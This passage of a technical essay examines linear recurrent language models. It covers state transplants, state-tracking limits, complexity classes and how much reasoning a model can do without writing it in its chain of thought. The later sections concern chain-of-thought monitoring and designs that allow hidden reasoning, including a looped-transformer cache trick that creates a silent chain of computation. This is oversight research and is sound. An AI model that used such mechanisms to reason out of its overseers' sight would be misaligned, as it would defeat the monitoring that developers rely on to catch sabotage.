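However, in Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the three Address layers' outputs at the final token worked as well as transplanting their states, although the outputs contain 12,288 numbers and the states about 1.6 million. The simpler transplant also works in transformers. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied the middle-layer residual vector at the last token from one prompt to another, and the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's text. They found evidence for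 this separation of question and text in most of the 18 transformers and 15 tasks they studied. Transformers also have a close counterpart to the Address block's query. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, moved the queries of a few attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from a prompt such as "find the fruit" to one that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in 86% of cases.

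Analysts can copy a transformer's cached keys and values much as they copy a recurrent state, but with finer control. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a transformer computed intermediate numbers while reading a row of 50 meaningless dots. Copying the cache for the whole row from one prompt into another raised the first prompt's number by 70 places in the model's ranking, and copying only the 12 positions where that number was readable raised it by 65. Researchers can also copy keys and values separately, as *Context or Knowledge* (2026) did to change whether a model attributed its answer to the prompt or to its own knowledge.

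A recurrent state doesn't offer such a choice of positions. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing expands the state matrix back into tokens, although copying it takes the same effort for a prompt of any length. Damage to the convolution history can also spread to the state. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased this history in Qwen3.5-9B and let the model continue processing tokens. The damaged history soon left the convolution's window, but by then it had altered what the model wrote to the state. Restoring the state after four tokens brought later predictions about ten times closer to normal than restoring the history did.

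Zeng and colleagues copied only whole states, but linearity would allow a more precise transplant. The unrolled sum splits an Address layer's state exactly into what each token wrote, so researchers could copy only the part written at the queried key and check whether that alone redirects the answer. Young replaced single writes in Qwen3.5, which shows that such an edit is feasible.

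## Parallel scans, computational limits and hidden reasoning

Associativity may also help with oversight indirectly, by limiting how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Many language models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps for signs of mistakes or bad intentions, which works best if the model can't do the same reasoning without writing it down. Recurrent models seem worrying here because their state passes from token to token without appearing in the text.

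The worry about hidden reasoning seems exaggerated. A parallel scan can compute the states for a million tokens in about 20 rounds, so the recurrence can't be doing a million steps of work that all depend on each other. For a task that needs more sequential steps than its layers provide, the model would have to write down intermediate results.

### Keeping track of swapped objects

Suppose five balls lie in positions 1 to 5 and a text lists swaps between positions. "Swap 1 and 3, then swap 3 and 5" moves the ball in position 1 to position 5, but the same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 3. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't track the balls through lists of every length. Earlier work had shown the same limit for transformers.

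The proof starts from the unrolled sum, where the only long chains are products of transitions. These are powers of one matrix in S4 and ordinary products of numbers in Mamba. A circuit with a constant number of layers can compute both if its gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are on. Tracking five objects seems to need a circuit that gets deeper as the list grows. This last step assumes that two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, which is widely believed but unproven.

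In experiments, a one-layer nonlinear recurrent network learned such tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences whenever the order of the steps mattered, and transformers needed at least as many layers as the other two. A one-layer linear recurrence also succeeded when it could compute a full transition matrix from each token, so the limit doesn't come from linearity. A scan can still run such a model.

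### Transitions that flip and swap

The two-object version of the task is parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd. A recurrence can track this with a single number that stays the same when the token is 0 and becomes 1 minus itself when the token is 1. The update for a 1 has a transition of −1, but Mamba's transition exp(−ΔₜΛ) is always positive. On a long run of ones, a positive transition makes the state approach a limit or keep growing, so a layer with finite precision eventually can't tell odd from even. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same problem affects DeltaNet, whose transition has eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

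They fixed it by extending the range to [−1, 1]. In Mamba, a transition of s becomes 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet, I − βkkᵀ becomes I − 2βkkᵀ. Suppose two state entries are 3 and 7, β is 1 and the key is (1, −1)/√2. The original DeltaNet transition averages the entries, giving 5 and 5, while the new one swaps them, giving 7 and 3.

The table shows scaled accuracy, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for the best of three training runs. Grazzi and colleagues trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256.

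| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | – | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Mamba still does badly at modular arithmetic because its state entries never mix. Even counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which Mamba's real diagonal transition matrices don't have. DeltaNet can produce them by combining two reflections into a rotation.

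Rearranging five objects takes up to four swaps, but DeltaNet makes at most one per token. When each token encoded at most one swap, one modified DeltaNet layer learned to track all five objects. With arbitrary rearrangements, every model failed before 30 tokens. With each rearrangement spread over four tokens, a five-layer modified DeltaNet tracked the objects through about 50 rearrangements.

The change requires no extra computation, and the model can still be run with a parallel scan because its transitions depend only on the input. Grazzi and colleagues trained a modified DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters without instability. It predicted code and mathematics better than the original and performed about equally well on general language tasks.

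### How much sequential work each model can do

In 2026, Merrill and colleagues ranked recurrent models by the hardest problems they can solve. The last column gives the depth, ignoring constant factors, of a circuit of two-input logic gates that can do the same computation on n tokens.

| Class | In plain words | Models | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | a constant number of rounds, with gates that can count any number of inputs | transformers, S4, Mamba | log n |
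| NC¹ | about log n rounds of two-input logic | models whose transitions only move and rescale state entries | log n |
| PNC¹ | about log n rounds of addition and multiplication, then a check whether the result is positive | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | log n × log* n |
| L | a sequential program whose memory grows only with log n | nonlinear recurrences with limited precision | log² n |
| P | any sequential program whose running time is a polynomial in n | nonlinear recurrences with higher precision | probably more than any power of log n |

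The factor log* n grows extremely slowly, and Merrill and colleagues put it at 3 for current context lengths. For a million tokens, the depths in the first four rows are about 20, 20, 60 and 400. Every linear recurrence falls in PNC¹ or below, whatever its transitions. As in the 2024 paper, the separations between the classes depend on unproven conjectures.

A linear update can't compare the input with the state, because its gates don't depend on the state. This comparison is useful in a problem where the model reads a starting point and a list of arrows, sorted by where they begin, and must decide whether the arrows lead to a given target. A nonlinear recurrence can store the current point, compare it with the start of each arrow, and replace it with the arrow's end when the two match.

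All the models did well on graphs with up to 100 points, the sizes used in training. On graphs with 101 to 300 points, only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect. A second task was to multiply long chains of small matrices. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also did well on this task, while Mamba and the transformer did poorly.

Extra expressive power is a disadvantage for oversight, because a model that can track more in its state needs to write less down. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves that such a model needs to write less on a task in which it reads a string of bits and then a position. The answer is the bit at that position, flipped if the whole string contains an odd number of ones. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the string contains three ones, so the answer is 1.

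A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing any intermediate tokens, whereas a model with only attention layers has to write a number of tokens that grows as a power of the input length. A pure Gated DeltaNet fails no matter how many tokens it writes, unless its state can hold nearly the whole string, because it learns the position only after reading the bits. These results assume constant numerical precision. The task is artificial, but it is a clear case where adding a linear recurrence to a transformer makes written reasoning unnecessary.

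### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) makes the informal argument quantitative. It treats a model as a circuit and marks some points as interpretable, normally the input, the output and every written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

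Each gate in the circuit can either combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition or multiplication, or apply a function, such as an exponential, to one number. Combining n numbers with an associative operation therefore needs a tree of depth log₂ n. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so in practice the method gives upper bounds on the minimum depth.

For Gemma 3 1B, a small transformer, the bound on depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Four of the model's layers attend to the whole text, and each adds log₂ T for the sum that scales the attention weights and another log₂ T for the weighted sum of values. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the depth is at most 4,490. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, has a bound of 11,662.

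In general, for L layers and activations of D numbers, the bounds are as follows, up to a constant factor:

- transformer: L(log T + log D)
- general recurrent blocks: (L + T) log D

In a recurrent network, a path can move up through at most L layers and sideways through at most T tokens, and each move adds about log D to the total. With L = 32 layers, D = 4,096 numbers per activation and T = 1,048,576 tokens, the transformer expression comes to 1,024 and the recurrent one to about 12.6 million.

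### The depth of a linear recurrence

The recurrent bound covers any update, including nonlinear ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss linear recurrences or scans, so the following bound is a derivation from their counting rule, not a result stated in the paper. For a layer whose transitions are numbers or diagonal matrices:

1. The layer computes the gates, keys and writes for all tokens at once, because none of them depends on the state. This takes depth of about log D.
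2. Merging two steps of the recurrence takes one multiplication and one addition, so its depth is 2.
3. Merging is associative, so a tree combines T steps in log₂ T rounds, with a total depth of 2 log₂ T.
4. Reading the state with a query takes one multiplication and a sum, which adds at most about log D.

For L layers, the depth bound is L(log T + log D), the same as for a transformer. Even the scan's depth of 2 log₂ T matches that of a full-attention layer. At 1,048,576 tokens, the scan adds a depth of 40, while computing the states one after another would add about 2.1 million.

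Gated DeltaNet and related models need deeper computations because their transitions are full matrices. Merging two steps for a state with n rows takes a round of multiplications followed by sums of up to n + 1 terms. For n = 128, each merge has a depth of 9, and a scan over a million tokens has a depth of 180. The bound becomes L(log D + log n · log T), which still grows only logarithmically with T.

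These models update the state one token at a time when they generate text, but the bound still applies because the scan computes the same function apart from rounding. Every input to that function is a visible token, so a long text doesn't give the state a long history that is hidden from the reader.

### Which architectures raise the depth

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more specific definition of opaque serial depth for developers to use when reporting it. Under this definition, a written token interrupts a path only if three conditions hold: pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point, nobody has since added new kinds of output there, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Developers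 can therefore estimate the depth before training a model.

For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 by this method, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure, mainly because a single gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Depths are therefore comparable only if they follow the same convention.

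Sheffield and colleagues are most concerned about designs that let a model take many reasoning steps without producing ordinary text in between. Examples include feeding the final hidden vector back into the first layer, inventing tokens with no human meaning, passing on mixtures of tokens, and storing activations as long-term memories. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth of the computation by a thousand.

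Their appendix puts linear recurrences in a milder group. Because an equivalent parallel computation exists, it says, Mamba adds a logarithmic overhead and DeltaNet adds a somewhat larger one, a power of a logarithm. This agrees with the derivation above. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, also belong to this group if the number of loops is small.

A moderate increase can still be noticeable, as in Kimi K3. The model has 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use global attention, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*. If the states have 128 rows, the derivation gives the 69 recurrent layers a combined scan depth of up to 12,420 at a million tokens, compared with 2,760 if each transition were a single number. Sheffield and colleagues call the model's higher depth "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than the same depth from additional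 layers.

Transformers can lose the logarithmic bound too. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped transformer that runs up to ten passes per token but keeps only five cache slots. The sixth pass overwrites the first pass's slot, so the first pass on the next token can read the sixth pass's result. Over many tokens, this creates a hidden chain of computation that grows with the length of the text.

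### What low depth leaves open

The scan shows that a shallow computation produced the state, but an analyst still has to find out what each part of the state represents. The guarantee also covers only tasks that need many sequential steps. Sheffield and colleagues expect serious sabotage to require planning over many steps, but a shallow model can still consider many options in parallel, and several thousand operations per token allow some silent reasoning.

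Low depth also does not ensure that the written reasoning is honest or legible. Under Redwood's definition, a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as an interruption. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a much less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors, although the company's chief scientist says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

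The measure can also exaggerate the risk. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation adds about 12,200 to the depth, but it can't carry out hidden planning because each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

The scan argument therefore puts linear recurrent models at best roughly on par with transformers. Mamba-type layers have the same kind of bound as attention, and delta-rule layers have a slightly worse one. The advantage of linear recurrent models is over recurrent networks with nonlinear states.

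### The return of nonlinear recurrence

That advantage may not last, because nonlinear recurrent models are becoming competitive again. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that older nonlinear recurrences did badly at language mainly because their states were too small. Its model has a matrix state, like linear attention, but applies a nonlinear function at every step. Tri Dao, who co-created Mamba, is a coauthor.

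In hybrids with 7 billion parameters, replacing the Gated DeltaNet layers with M²RNN layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 points and used recurrent states a third of the size. Replacing one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer gave similar gains in accuracy and barely slowed training. Hybrids with one M²RNN layer scored up to 8 points higher on LongBench, a test of long-context ability, than leading hybrids with only linear recurrences.

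Nonlinear steps can in principle be merged in a tree too, because composing functions is always associative. One could list the next state for every possible current state and then combine the lists. But a state of 128 16-bit numbers has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, while Redwood's definition allows at most 10²⁶ gates in a circuit. A linear step avoids this problem because a matrix and a vector describe it completely.

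The alternative is to repeat a scan on linear approximations of the nonlinear steps. Mishra and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because it needs a lot of memory and nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a model will require. But it can be fast if the network's behaviour is predictable enough. Merrill and colleagues cite a result that the time then grows with log² T.

Without such a shortcut, a single M²RNN layer makes the bound on opaque serial depth grow with T. At a million tokens, that layer allows a chain of a million nonlinear updates, even if every other layer is attention or a linear recurrence.
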